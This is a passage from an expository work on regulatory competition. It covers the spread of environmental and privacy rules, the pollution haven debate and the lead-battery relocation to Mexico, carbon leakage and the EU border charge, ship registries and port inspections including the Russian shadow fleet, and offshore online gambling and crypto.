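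The critics are partly right, since Vogel's theory depends on companies wanting to raise their rivals' costs. German carmakers gained an advantage from the same limits that made European cars cleaner. Environmental groups and exporters often support the same rule for different reasons, which makes it more likely to pass.

However, protection alone can't explain why a rule spreads. A rule spreads in the way Vogel describes only if some foreign companies can comply with it and expect to gain from it. No foreign manufacturer met the Japanese ski standard of 1986, so none had reason to want it in its own country.

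Still, a rule that has spread widely may be a bad one. Its popularity with exporters shows that they can afford to comply, but it is little evidence that the public benefit is worth the cost. Exhaust limits, at least, seem to have been affordable for industry. A review by Franckx found no discernible long-run harm to the car industry's performance, but also no strong evidence for the claim that such limits make companies more productive overall.

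### When the leaders loosen their rules

US law normally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars. California can do so if the federal government grants it a waiver, and other states may then copy its rules. In June 2025 President Trump signed congressional resolutions canceling three of these waivers, including the one for California's plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. California and ten other states sued.

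California had just as many car buyers after the resolutions as before, but a higher government had taken away its authority to regulate what they bought. Market size is therefore of little use to a state that needs someone else's permission to make rules. (No outside government has that kind of legal control over the EU, although the airline case shows that others can still put pressure on it.)

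The carmakers' main trade group supported the cancellation, arguing that companies could not meet the sales targets. In Vogel's theory, companies ask for a wider rule once they have paid to comply, and many carmakers were still far from that point. The 2035 plan was also easy to confine to the states that adopted it, because a carmaker could sell electric cars there and gasoline cars everywhere else without changing any model.

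The EU is loosening some of its own rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Its changes to the GDPR are significant, according to IAPP's *Notes on the updated global privacy law and DPA directory*. Bradford had predicted that the strongest limit on the EU's influence would come from within, but she expected national governments to impose it by taking powers back from Brussels.

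If the EU relaxes a rule, companies that follow it worldwide by choice can relax their practices everywhere at once. Countries that copied the rule into their own law will keep it until they change that law, so the copied laws may outlast the companies' voluntary compliance, although enforcement is often weak.

The proposal would also adopt an idea from abroad by having websites respect privacy choices that a user's browser sends automatically. California, Colorado and several other US states already require this when users opt out of having their data sold or shared.

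## Whether strict rules drive factories abroad

A large market can make foreign companies change what they sell there, but it has much less influence over how they run their factories elsewhere. A company can also avoid a factory rule at home by closing the factory and opening another where the rule doesn't apply. Economists have studied such moves for decades, mostly by looking at pollution rules. These rules cost some industries far more than others, and the US government used to survey manufacturers about what they spent on pollution control.

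### An effect and a hypothesis

In the early 1990s, critics of the North American Free Trade Agreement predicted that polluting factories would move to Mexico, ruining its environment and destroying jobs in the United States and Canada. *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* (Taylor, 2004) pointed out that research on such predictions had sometimes confused two claims.

The *pollution haven effect* means that stricter environmental rules reduce a country's net exports or investment in polluting industries, other things equal. The *pollution haven hypothesis* is the stronger claim that freer trade moves polluting industry to countries with lax rules. If new rules add 2 percent to the cost of American steel and steel imports rise a little as a result, that rise is the effect. But if American steelmakers still have cheaper energy and better equipment than Mexican ones, removing tariffs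 could expand the American industry and shrink the Mexican one. The hypothesis would then be false despite the effect. It can be true only if the effect outweighs everything else that decides where industries settle.

The hypothesis comes from a model that Taylor and Brian Copeland published in 1994. In it, a rich North and a poor South differ only in the skills of their workers. Richer people will pay more for a clean environment, so the North has stricter rules and its polluting goods cost more to make. When the two start to trade freely, the polluting industries move south. Pollution falls in the North but rises in the South and worldwide.

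The model produces this result because it leaves out every other reason for trade. For example, many polluting industries need a lot of capital, and rich countries have more of it. In the model, the South's government weighs the extra pollution against the extra income, and both regions gain from trade, so this is not a race to the bottom.

### When moving pays

A company deciding whether to move a plant compares a saving it will collect every year with a cost it must pay at once. Let S be the yearly saving, M the cost of moving, n the number of years the plant will run and r the discount rate, which reflects the fact that money is worth less the later it arrives. The company moves if

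S × [1 − (1 + r)^−n] / r > M

A hypothetical plant costs $100 million a year to run, would cost $30 million to move and has ten years left. At a discount rate of 8 percent, saving one dollar a year over those ten years is worth $6.71 today.

| Saving from laxer rules | Border charge per year | Net saving per year | Value over ten years | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | none | $2 million | $13.4 million | Stays |
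| 5 percent | none | $5 million | $33.6 million | Moves |
| 5 percent | $1 million | $4 million | $26.8 million | Stays |

In the last row, the home country charges $1 million a year on goods the plant would send back if it moved, which is enough to keep the plant there. Without the charge, the company breaks even on moving at a saving of about 4.5 percent.

Few industries could save much by moving to escape pollution rules. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, reported that the average American manufacturing industry spent 1.22 percent of its value added on controlling pollution between 1977 and 1986. (Value added is roughly sales minus the cost of materials, so the share of total costs was smaller.) Spending ranged from 0.025 percent of value added for magazine publishers to 11.8 percent for smelters of metals such as copper. A company could save the whole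 amount only by moving to a country with no pollution rules.

The cost of moving varies just as much. When a plant wears out, its owner has to build a new one anyway, and building it abroad may cost only $5 million more than building it at home, so a 2 percent saving is enough to justify going abroad. Strict rules may therefore influence where companies build new factories even if they close few working ones.

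### Why early studies found so little

Most early studies compared industries or countries at a single time and found no clear effect. Some even found that industries with high pollution costs exported more. As late as 2014, Dechezleprêtre and Sato concluded in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* that the effect on the location of trade and investment was negligible compared with factors such as market conditions and the quality of the workforce.

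One popular explanation was that pollution control costs too little to matter. Another came from the business scholar Michael Porter, who argued that strict rules push companies to innovate and can make them more competitive. Dechezleprêtre and Sato found ample evidence that rules encourage cleaner technology, but the resulting gains did not seem to cover companies' full cost of complying.

Levinson and Taylor thought the fault lay in comparing industries at a single point in time. The United States bought relatively clean goods from Mexico, which had many low-paid workers, and relatively dirty ones from Canada, which had forests and minerals. Anyone making that comparison would conclude that lax Mexican rules attracted no dirty industry and that Canada, a rich country with strict rules, was the pollution haven.

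Rules and industry location also influence each other. A government may regulate an industry less strictly when it is losing sales to imports, so weak rules and high imports appear together. Figures on pollution control costs can mislead too. Suppose half the companies in an industry spend 1 percent of their value added on pollution control and the other half spend 5 percent, for an average of 3 percent. The government tightens its rules, and the dirtier half moves abroad. The survey now covers only the cleaner companies, which spend perhaps 1.5 percent. In the data, pollution control costs have fallen while imports have risen, even though the rules became stricter.

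Averaging mobile and immobile industries together can also hide the effect of strict rules on the mobile ones. Josh Ederington, Levinson and Jenny Minier argued in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005) that industries with high pollution costs tend to be the least mobile. A smelter, for example, is expensive to build and may depend on a nearby mine, port or power station. *Pollution Havens* (2022) lists their study among several finding that stricter American rules raise net imports.

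### What American imports showed

Levinson and Taylor avoided the first problem by following the same 130 or so manufacturing industries and their trade with Mexico and Canada from 1977 to 1986, when pollution costs roughly doubled as a share of value added. Lasting advantages, such as Canada's forests, hardly changed over those ten years, so they had little effect on the comparison. When an industry's pollution costs rose by 1 percent, its net imports rose by about 0.2 percent from Mexico and 0.4 percent from Canada.

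To deal with the two-way influence, they predicted each industry's costs from conditions in the states where it was concentrated, such as local incomes and pollution from other industries. These conditions affect how strict the rules are but should not otherwise affect the industry's trade. The estimates rose to about 0.4 percent for Mexico and 0.6 percent for Canada. The method's weak point is the assumption that these conditions have no other effect on trade, because a standard statistical check cast doubt on it. Several other ways of predicting the costs still gave a positive effect, though its size varied.

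For the average industry, the higher costs added $14 million a year to net imports from Mexico, while two-way trade with Mexico grew by $154 million. The figures for Canada were $79 million and $601 million. Pollution rules therefore accounted for roughly a tenth of the growth in trade. The rules had a larger effect in the 20 industries whose costs rose most, including oil refining, steel and leather tanning. By a rougher calculation, the rules added $302 million a year to those industries' net imports from Canada, while trade grew by $595 million.

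That is good evidence for the pollution haven effect but weak evidence for the pollution haven hypothesis. The effect appeared even in Canada, which was not a haven in the usual sense. Trade figures also can't show whether a factory moved, because an American company may lose orders to an existing Canadian one.

Rema Hanna (2010) studied investment by a panel of US-based multinationals. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) reports her finding that amendments to the Clean Air Act led these companies to invest more abroad, but not disproportionately in developing countries. When Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen began their study, there was still little direct evidence of a rich country's rule moving polluting production to a poorer one.

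### Used batteries and Mexican newborns

Nearly every car battery contains lead, and recyclers recover almost all of it by breaking up old batteries and melting the metal. Without good filters and enclosed buildings, lead dust escapes. Even small amounts can harm children and fetuses.

In January 2009 the United States cut the amount of lead it allowed in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic meter, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5. Old lead batteries count as hazardous waste. Because the United States has not ratified the main treaty on trade in such waste, it can export the batteries only to Canada and Mexico, with which it has separate agreements. Tanaka and colleagues could therefore look for displaced recycling in one poorer country, Mexico, instead of worldwide.

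The study first examined readings from air monitors within two miles of American plants that emitted lead. Where the air had exceeded the new limit, lead fell by 0.242 micrograms from an average of 0.549, relative to places that already met the limit. Most of the affected plants were battery recyclers. Of the 15 recyclers operating in 2007, ten were still running at the end of 2014.

Exports of used batteries to Mexico were flat from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled by the end of 2014. A statistical test placed the change in trend between May and August 2009. Because a recession was under way, the researchers also compared batteries with other exports in the same broad category, and battery exports still stood out. Value added at battery recyclers in Mexico grew by 62 percent between 2003 and 2008 and by 243 percent between 2008 and 2013, while average growth in similar industries fell from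 78 percent to −2 percent.

Because Mexico had no regular measurements of lead in the air outside its capital, Tanaka and colleagues used hospital records. They compared babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a recycling plant with those whose mothers lived two to four miles away, before and after 2009. By comparing births in the same hospital and year, they largely ruled out differences in medical care. In hospitals run by the Ministry of Health, which mainly serve poor families, the share of babies weighing less than 2.5 kg rose by 4.8 percentage points near the plants, from 12.8 percent, and average birth weight fell by 38.5 grams. Across all hospitals, the share rose by 2 points, from 9.5 percent. They found no clear effect in private hospitals or in public hospitals serving workers with social insurance.

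These effects are larger than most studies of pollution and birthweight have found. They are plausible because recycling plants emit unusually large amounts of lead, which is unusually toxic, and the mothers affected had little access to good care. The study's two main gaps are that it found no consistent effect on premature births and that nobody measured how much lead the mothers breathed.

The evidence for relocation itself is strong. In 2013 the Commission for Environmental Cooperation, a North American body, documented the rise in exports but said it could not state definitively that Mexico's looser standards were the cause, EcoAméricas reported. Tanaka and colleagues compared batteries with other goods, and recyclers with similar factories, which makes other explanations much less likely.

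The rule was not very expensive to meet. One estimate put the cost at $9.6 million a year for 14 American plants, or about $700,000 each. Discounted at 8 percent over ten years, that comes to $4.6 million per plant, which would hardly cover closing a factory and rebuilding it in Mexico. But a company could avoid that expense by trucking its batteries to a Mexican plant that already had room or could expand. Johnson Controls, a large auto-parts maker, had built a plant in Mexico around 2004. In 2009 it announced the first new American recycling plant in 20 years, so the stricter limit did not make recycling batteries in the United States impossible.

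The researchers accept that batteries may be unusual, because controlling the pollution is expensive for this industry and both old batteries and recovered lead are fairly easy to transport. They still expect more cases to turn up, and in a VoxEU column they criticized the World Bank for stating in 2020 that polluters had not fled to developing countries.

Relocation did not start a race to the bottom here. Mexico did not change its air limit while the industry grew, and in 2015 it tightened its rules for recycling plants after reports and press coverage of the danger. The trade still continued. *Improved Lead Battery Recycling*, by the advocacy group OK International, calculates that Clarios, the former battery business of Johnson Controls, sent 68 percent of the used batteries that went from the United States to Mexico in 2021.

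### Newer studies and their disagreements

Karlsson (2025), in *Do stringent environmental regulations really hurt competitiveness?*, examined trade among 31 countries from 1990 to 2006, using an index of how strict each country's environmental policy was. Differences in strictness had no detectable effect on manufacturing exports overall. In the five most polluting industries, when a country's policy became 10 percent stricter relative to a trading partner's, it exported 1.1 percent less to that partner.

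When Karlsson looked at nine polluting industries separately, the result was reliable in only three: iron and steel, industrial chemicals and other chemicals. Earlier researchers had classed these as mobile, which fits the argument of Ederington and colleagues. The result for polluting industries as a group is more fragile. It disappeared when Karlsson added each country's domestic sales to the data, then returned at twice the size when he also allowed for the general growth of international trade. He has good theoretical reasons for preferring the last version, but a reader who preferred another would reach a different conclusion.

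Karlsson suggests that older studies may have found little effect because there was little before 1990, when tariffs and shipping costs cancelled out the saving from laxer rules. Candau and Dienesch, in *Pollution Haven and Corruption Paradise*, developed a model in which factories stay near their customers until trade becomes cheap enough, then start to leave. In data on European companies' foreign affiliates from 2007 to 2009, they found that polluting businesses favored countries with lax standards and good access to the European market. Corruption added to the attraction by weakening the standards, although it also made doing business more expensive.

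Chiappini and Gerard (2025), in *Environmental regulation and foreign direct investments*, covered more countries and a later period, 2001 to 2018. They scored countries on their climate laws, membership of environmental treaties, and emissions. An increase of one standard deviation in a country's score was associated with 22.3 percent less foreign investment there. The link was stronger in emerging economies and absent in the 40 percent of cases with the lowest scores, which suggests that mild rules do not deter foreign investment.

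That figure probably overestimates how many factories are lost to pollution rules. It covers all foreign investment, including in banks and insurance companies, which don't run polluting factories. Countries that pass many climate laws may also differ in other ways that matter to investors. Chiappini and Gerard controlled for several of these, including corruption and trade barriers, but they too caution against treating the result as proof of causation.

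The study's most surprising finding is that investors responded to laws but not to enforcement. It measured enforcement by predicting a country's emissions from its mix of industries and checking whether actual emissions were lower. The study suggests that investors may treat a new law as a warning of future costs. But a country with many hydroelectric dams would also emit less than predicted, even if it enforced its laws poorly, so the measure may be too crude to detect an effect.

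In ProMarket (2026), Saleem and Gozgor report that South Asia's exports of some pollution-intensive goods have grown, but that the pattern is weaker and less consistent in data on individual industries. The region is a plausible pollution haven because it has weak enforcement and sells a great deal to rich countries with strict rules. However, they think that changes in demand, supply chains and the skills of South Asian companies explain at least as much of the growth as polluting industries moving there.

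These findings conflict less than they seem to. Karlsson examined what happens to exports when the gap between two countries' rules widens, which is the pollution haven effect. The South Asian study tested whether the gap explains why a region came to specialize in dirty goods, which is closer to the pollution haven hypothesis. That hypothesis has some support, though it doesn't hold everywhere. In *Sources of Comparative Advantage in Polluting Industries*, Broner, Bustos and Carvalho (2012) found that countries with laxer rules have an advantage in such industries.

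Researchers disagree about whether steel is a mobile industry. Karlsson treats it as mobile because it depends less than other industries on local resources, whereas Saleem and Gozgor describe it as tied to its location by heavy investment, transport and local customers. Both can be right about what they measure, because a German steel mill can lose export orders to a Turkish one within months of a new rule, although moving the mill might take a decade.

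### Carbon leakage and the border charge

The largest attempt to stop this kind of loss is in climate policy. *Carbon leakage* occurs when a climate rule in one country causes emissions to rise in another, for example because cement production moves there. A country that loses a lead plant at least gets cleaner air, but a ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted. If all the emissions avoided at home were produced abroad instead, the strict country would lose production without reducing warming.

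The EU makes power stations and factories hold a permit for each ton they emit. At first it protected industry mainly by giving permits away. In the example above, suppose permits account for $3 million of the $5 million the plant would save by leaving. If the government gives the plant those permits free for as long as it stays, the saving from moving falls to $2 million and the plant stays. But the government has to guess how many permits are enough, and Dechezleprêtre and Sato note that overcompensating firms can turn the protection into a large subsidy for heavy industry.

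The newer remedy is the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which puts a carbon cost on imports. In principle, a company that moves its plant out of the EU gains nothing on the goods it sends back. But like the $1 million charge in the example, the mechanism applies only to those goods. If the plant in the example sold half its output outside the EU, the charge would fall to $500,000 a year, the move would be worth $30.2 million, and the company would move the plant.

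Candau and Dienesch simulated how large a charge would have to be to cancel the attraction of laxer rules for the European companies in their data. The EU would have had to reduce access to its market by 13 percent for Morocco and Tunisia and by 31 percent for China. These percentages are reductions in a measure of potential sales, not tariff rates, but the researchers considered the Chinese figure close to prohibitive. Harmonizing environmental standards within Europe would have reduced relocation by only 6 percent, presumably because the widest gaps in standards were with countries outside Europe.

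Carbon leakage is hard to measure directly, so the case for the border charge rests largely on theory and models. Saleem and Gozgor report modelling evidence that the charge can reduce leakage, and they describe several ways it could fall short. If it covers steel but not machinery, a manufacturer can build a machine abroad from cheap foreign steel and import the machine. Companies can also avoid the charge by routing goods through a third country or lightly processing them on the way. And if foreign producers can claim an exemption because their government has a climate policy, they may qualify even when nobody enforces that policy.

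All of these problems arise because the EU is trying to enforce a rule about how goods are made when they arrive at a port. Customs officers need either emissions records from the foreign mill or a default figure for a typical mill. If they use the default, the cleanest mills get no credit for their lower emissions and the dirtiest pay too little. Records are more accurate, but somebody has to check them. A foreign company with one clean mill and one dirty mill could also send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without cutting its emissions.

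The charge also needs other governments to put up with it, which several refused to do over airline emissions.

The evidence on where leakage happens supports a narrow charge, since covering every industry would impose paperwork on many that were never going to move. Saleem and Gozgor expect the charge to work best in fairly mobile industries, such as parts of the chemical industry, provided it covers enough products and the EU enforces it. In cement and steel, they expect less relocation but gradual losses as companies cut production at home or put off new investment. A government would miss those losses if it counted only factory closures.

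### From pollution rules to safety rules

The pollution studies give some reason to doubt companies that threaten to leave over a modest safety cost. For most manufacturers, the saving from laxer rules is small compared with the cost of moving and the advantages of staying near customers and skilled workers. A rule may also be worth having even if some jobs are lost. Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite an estimate that the health benefits of the US Clean Air Act were about a hundred times its cost in lost employment.

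The threat to leave is more believable when moving is cheap. If the $100 million plant could move for $1 million instead of $30 million, a saving of $150,000 a year would be enough to justify the move. A crypto miner is closer to that position than a steelmaker. The research covers factories much better than businesses whose main assets are staff and software, so it can't show how readily an AI company would move.

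The American surveys also measured only part of what a safety rule can cost. They recorded what companies spent on pollution control, and a survey like that would miss the cost of delay, which can matter far more to a drug company than the price of its tests.

Where the harm falls matters as much as whether the company leaves. If a country's rule protects workers or neighbors, as the lead limit did, its own people are safer even when the plant moves abroad, but people near the new plant face the danger instead. If the harm crosses borders, as it does with carbon emissions, the country may lose both the business and the power to inspect the plant while remaining exposed.

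## Ships that choose their regulator

A shipowner can change a ship's regulator with some paperwork and keep the ship on the same route with the same cargo, whereas a company that moves production to escape a rule has to build or buy another factory.

A merchant ship has the nationality of the country where it is registered, and it flies that country's flag. On the high seas, normally only that country, the *flag state*, has authority over the ship. Some countries mostly register ships owned by their own citizens and companies. Others, called *open registries* or, less politely, flags of convenience, accept foreign owners on easy terms in return for fees.

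A Greek company can own a tanker built in South Korea, register it in Liberia and hire a Filipino crew. Liberia must then certify that the tanker is safe and enforce the rules on the crew's qualifications and working conditions. Like most flag states, it leaves much of the inspecting to classification societies, private bodies that check ships against international rules. The owner must still follow those rules because Liberia has to apply the safety treaties it has joined. But an owner who compares registries may find lower taxes, more freedom in hiring and, in some registries, officials who rarely check closely.

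Liberia's registry had 447 million tons of carrying capacity at the start of 2026, Panama's had 350 million and the Marshall Islands' had 318 million, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). Together they held about 45 percent of the world total. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* puts the share of the ten largest open registries at 55 percent in 2025, and broader definitions put the share above 70 percent. Greek companies own more capacity than those of any other country, but only 789 ships fly the Greek flag.

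### A link that nobody defined

Panama, Liberia and Honduras became popular with foreign shipowners after the Second World War, and trade unions soon complained about safety and working conditions. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025) traces the legal response in *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’*. In 1956 the United Nations' legal experts proposed requiring a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, and letting other countries consider that link when deciding whether to recognize the ship's nationality. A conference in 1958 kept the link but dropped the part about recognition. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea still requires a genuine link but doesn't define it.

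An international tribunal settled the remaining question in a case about the *Saiga*, a ship flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Guinea argued that it didn't have to recognize the ship's nationality because Saint Vincent had no authority over the owner or operator. The tribunal disagreed, holding that the required link between a ship and its flag state is meant to make flag states do their job and gives other countries no grounds for challenging a registration. A country that suspects a flag state of poor oversight can report the problem to that same state.

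Governments also tried a stricter treaty, the 1986 convention on ship registration, which was to take effect once 40 countries with a quarter of the world's tonnage had joined. The United Nations' *Convention des Nations Unies sur les conditions d'immatriculation des navires*, the official record of its membership, lists 15 countries, including Liberia but not Panama or the Marshall Islands. Countries with open registries had little reason to join, since they earn money from foreign owners and the treaty had no penalty for staying out.

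### The ports' answer

A ship has to load and unload somewhere, and in port it is under the authority of the local government. In 1982 a group of European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, or Paris MoU, under which they inspect foreign ships by a common method. Acting together matters because a port that inspected strictly on its own could lose cargo to a laxer one down the coast. The Paris MoU now has 27 active members, including Canada, and one suspended member, Russia. Eight other regional agreements work similarly, and the US Coast Guard runs its own inspections.

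Port inspectors can check some things that customs officers cannot, because a ship brings its machinery, crew and working conditions into port. In late 2024, Paris MoU inspectors paid special attention to wages and employment contracts on 3,863 ships and detained 30 of them over what they found. But papers can be false, and an inspector sees the ship for only a few hours.

The inspectors can't visit every ship, so a database assigns each one a risk level based on its age, type, flag, classification society, operating company and past inspections. According to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile*, a poorly performing company adds two points to a ship's risk score, and two or more detentions in the past three years add one more. To count as low risk, a ship needs a flag with a good record, a high-performing company and classification society, and no more than five defects at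 any inspection in the past three years.

The Paris MoU's *Selection scheme* makes high-risk ships due for inspection five to six months after their last one, standard-risk ships after 10 to 12 months and low-risk ships after 24 to 36. If the period ends without an inspection, inspectors must board the ship at its next port call. They can also board early after a collision or a complaint. High-risk ships get the most thorough inspection, as do oil tankers, bulk carriers and some other types that are more than 12 years old.

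### What a detention costs

If inspectors find a serious danger, they detain the ship until the owner has dealt with it. The owner pays for repairs and loses the ship's earnings in the meantime. The detention also counts against the operating company's ranking, which depends on its whole fleet (UK P&I Club, *New Inspection Regime*, 2010), so the company's other ships may face more inspections. Repeated detentions can lead to a ban from all the members' ports. Of the 45 bans between 2023 and 2025, 33 were for repeated detentions, 11 for failing to go to an agreed repair yard, and one for leaving while under detention.

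Suppose a neglected ship earns $20,000 a day and each detention lasts ten days, costing the owner $200,000 in lost earnings. If inspectors detain the ship 30 percent of the times they board, one inspection a year costs the owner $60,000 on average, and two cost $120,000. An owner who saves $100,000 a year by skimping on maintenance therefore profits with one inspection a year but loses money with two. If the ship never enters a port that inspects, the owner keeps the whole saving.

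### Ranking the flags

The FAA rates a foreign aviation regulator by visiting it, whereas the Paris MoU ranks a flag by what inspectors find on its ships. It allows a detention rate of 7 percent, plus or minus a margin for luck. For a flag with N inspections over three years, the limits are

7% × N ± [0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)]

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the black list, one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the white list, and the rest go on the grey list. Cameroon is on the black list because it had 44 detentions in 138 inspections, and the upper limit for that many inspections is 15. Liberia is on the white list because it had 276 detentions in 6,319 inspections, and the lower limit is 408. The table uses figures from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

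| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Greece | 544 | 15 | 2.8% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

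The average for all flags was about 4 percent. The big open registries therefore fall on both sides of the average, worse than the best traditional flags but far better than the worst small registries. The ten black-listed flags accounted for about 5 percent of inspections but a fifth of detentions. One of them, Viet Nam, is not usually considered an open registry, so openness alone is a poor guide to safety.

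Detention rates are a rough measure of a registry's oversight. Inspectors more often check ships they already distrust, and the rates also vary by type of ship. In 2025, inspectors detained 6.8 percent of the general cargo ships they inspected but only 2 percent of the container ships, so a registry full of old cargo ships would look bad even if its officials were careful. The shipowners' association ICS rates registries on 19 indicators, including port inspections and the treaties a country has joined. The five largest open registries each have at most one negative mark, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026), though many of the association's members presumably use those registries.

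### How some registries became respectable

Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that a small state can now control its ships with a few offices in shipping centers, good classification societies, help from other governments and a willingness to strike bad ships off the register. In the 1950s many people thought a country needed a navy, ports and consulates around the world to do this. Private companies run the Liberian and Marshall Islands registries, both of which have good reputations.

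The rankings give registries a commercial reason to be careful. A white-listed flag is one of the conditions for low-risk status, which can cut a ship's inspections from one a year to one every two or three years. A registry with a good record can offer owners this advantage, but can lose it by accepting too many ships in poor condition. The Liberian and Marshall Islands registries have both grown rapidly over the past decade, which is hard to explain as a simple race to the bottom.

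It is less clear how much safer port inspection has made shipping. The Paris black list shrank from 14 flags in 2018 to ten in the latest ranking, but the detention rate rose from about 3.2 percent to 4.18 percent over the same period. The Paris MoU fears that standards are slipping, though it found no single kind of defect behind the rise. Stricter inspectors or better targeting could also raise the rate, so the rate alone can't show whether ships have become more dangerous.

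Accidents would be a better test. The Tokyo MoU, the Asia-Pacific counterpart, carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025 and credits its work with reducing casualties, citing a falling casualty rate that is strongly correlated with the detention rate (*Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*). Inspections could have produced this pattern by driving out bad ships, but so could owners replacing old ships with newer ones for other reasons. Inspection very probably helps, since a ship with working fire doors is safer than one without, but this correlation doesn't show how much it reduces casualties.

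### Tankers that stay away

All of this depends on ships needing ports that inspect them. At the end of 2022, Western governments capped the price of Russian crude oil carried on their companies' ships or covered by their companies' insurance. A *shadow fleet* of mostly old tankers with obscure owners emerged to carry oil outside the cap and other sanctions. According to the *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) from KSE Institute, a research center in Kyiv, 184 of the 285 tankers carrying Russian oil in October 2026 belonged to this fleet, and 93 percent of those 184 were more than 15 years old.

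A tanker can load at a Russian port on the Baltic, pass Denmark and sail to Asia without stopping at a port in the EU. The Paris MoU acknowledges that such ships fall outside its inspection system. China and India, the main known destinations, take part in other inspection agreements, but they want the oil and have less reason to turn the ships away.

The rankings largely miss these tankers too. Tankers flying Sierra Leone's flag carried 19 percent of the shadow fleet's Russian exports in October 2026, yet the flag is on the Paris grey list, with only ten detentions in 172 inspections. A flag needs at least 30 inspections in three years to be ranked. Tankers flying Equatorial Guinea's flag carried 11 percent of the exports, but that flag does not appear among those inspected in 2025. The shadow fleet made Gabon's registry the world's fastest-growing in 2024, but Paris inspectors carried out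 only two inspections of Gabonese ships in 2025, and neither led to a detention.

Changing flags also helps a tanker stay ahead of governments that press registries to remove it. Between December 2025 and October 2026, 41 tankers carried Russian oil under Equatorial Guinea's flag. Twenty of them had switched from the flag of Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and 12 had already switched again, mostly to Russia's.

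Other ships fly a *false flag*, claiming registration in a country that never granted it. Some get their papers from websites posing as official registries, occasionally for countries that have no international registry. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process* (2026) cites an estimate that 113 falsely flagged tankers carried $5.4 billion of oil in the first nine months of 2025.

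### From false flags to the Russian flag

A ship flying a false flag is legally stateless, so warships may board it on the high seas to check its nationality. In the first half of 2026, authorities boarded and detained about 13 tankers in European or British waters, according to FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026). On December 1 an EU naval force boarded the *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it was stateless.

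The boardings seem to have reduced the use of false flags. Wickenden (2026), in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, counted 40 shadow vessels under false flags at the end of October, down from 112 a year earlier. They carried only 3 percent of the shadow fleet's Russian oil that month. But the share carried under Russia's own flag rose from 6 to 47 percent over the same year. A foreign navy can't board a Russian-flagged tanker on the ground that it is stateless, and stopping one means a confrontation with Russia.

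The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, had identified 587 falsely flagged ships worldwide by November 2026, up from 529 in April (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). The count covers every kind of ship, not just tankers carrying Russian oil. In April the IMO adopted guidelines on checking owners and documents before registering a ship, but they aren't binding.

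When shipowners choose their regulator, coastal countries can end up paying for accidents. The *Caroline Bezengi*, a 25-year-old tanker carrying 800,000 barrels of Russian crude, ran aground in a marine reserve off Oman. FleetLeaks' commentary *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) reports that the ship's registered owner had already dissolved and no insurer had come forward, and it puts the cleanup at $200 million to $500 million.

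Cavalcanti de Mello Filho proposes that countries should be able to disregard a flag if its government knowingly shelters such ships, even though the registration remains valid. He argues that a flag state's exclusive authority comes with a duty to control its ships, so a government that refuses to control them can't insist on that authority. The argument is sensible, but the *Saiga* ruling is an obstacle, and someone has to decide which governments are unwilling to control their ships and which are merely bad at it. The proposal would also be much easier to use against Gabon than against Russia.

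## Online gambling and crypto: services that cross borders without goods

Online casinos and crypto exchanges (websites where people trade digital currencies such as bitcoin) deliver nothing that a coast guard or customs officer could stop. A tanker avoiding inspectors, by comparison, still has to sail past some country's coast. Both kinds of online business have a financial reason to escape regulation. Governments want casinos to keep out children, and they want exchanges to check who their customers are so that criminals can't launder money. Much of the cost of complying is lost revenue from the customers a company turns away.

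### A business in five countries

Someone in Ohio might play poker on a site owned by a company in Cyprus that holds its license in Curaçao, rents servers in Canada and employs its staff in Costa Rica. Ohio has the strongest reason to protect the player but little power over the site, because the company has no office there to search. Curaçao could revoke the license, but it earns fees from the company and few of the players live there. If Canada shut down the servers, the company could rent others elsewhere, perhaps the same day.

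An online casino can also move its whole business cheaply, so the relocation costs that keep most factories at home do little to hold it in place. *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute* (Wohl, 2009) compares American resort casinos, which cost up to $300 million to build, with an early online casino that cost $1.5 million and employed 17 people. The online casino also had a higher profit margin, at 24 percent compared with 8 to 16 percent for the resorts.

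Some crypto exchanges split their operations into so many parts that a government can't find out which part serves its citizens. *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Off-shore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026), a report by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which reviews countries' money-laundering laws, describes a case from Spain. Spanish investigators asked local exchanges about certain customers, and the exchanges replied that a branch abroad served them. The supposed branch was an independent, unlicensed company that only processed data, and it disputed Spain's right to ask for the information.

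### Antigua takes the United States to court

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 70,000 people, began licensing online gambling companies in the 1990s. By 2001 it had 93 of them, with 1,900 employees, and only tourism employed more people. Most of the customers were in other countries. Wohl cites an estimate that Americans supplied 60 percent of the world's online gambling revenue in 2003.

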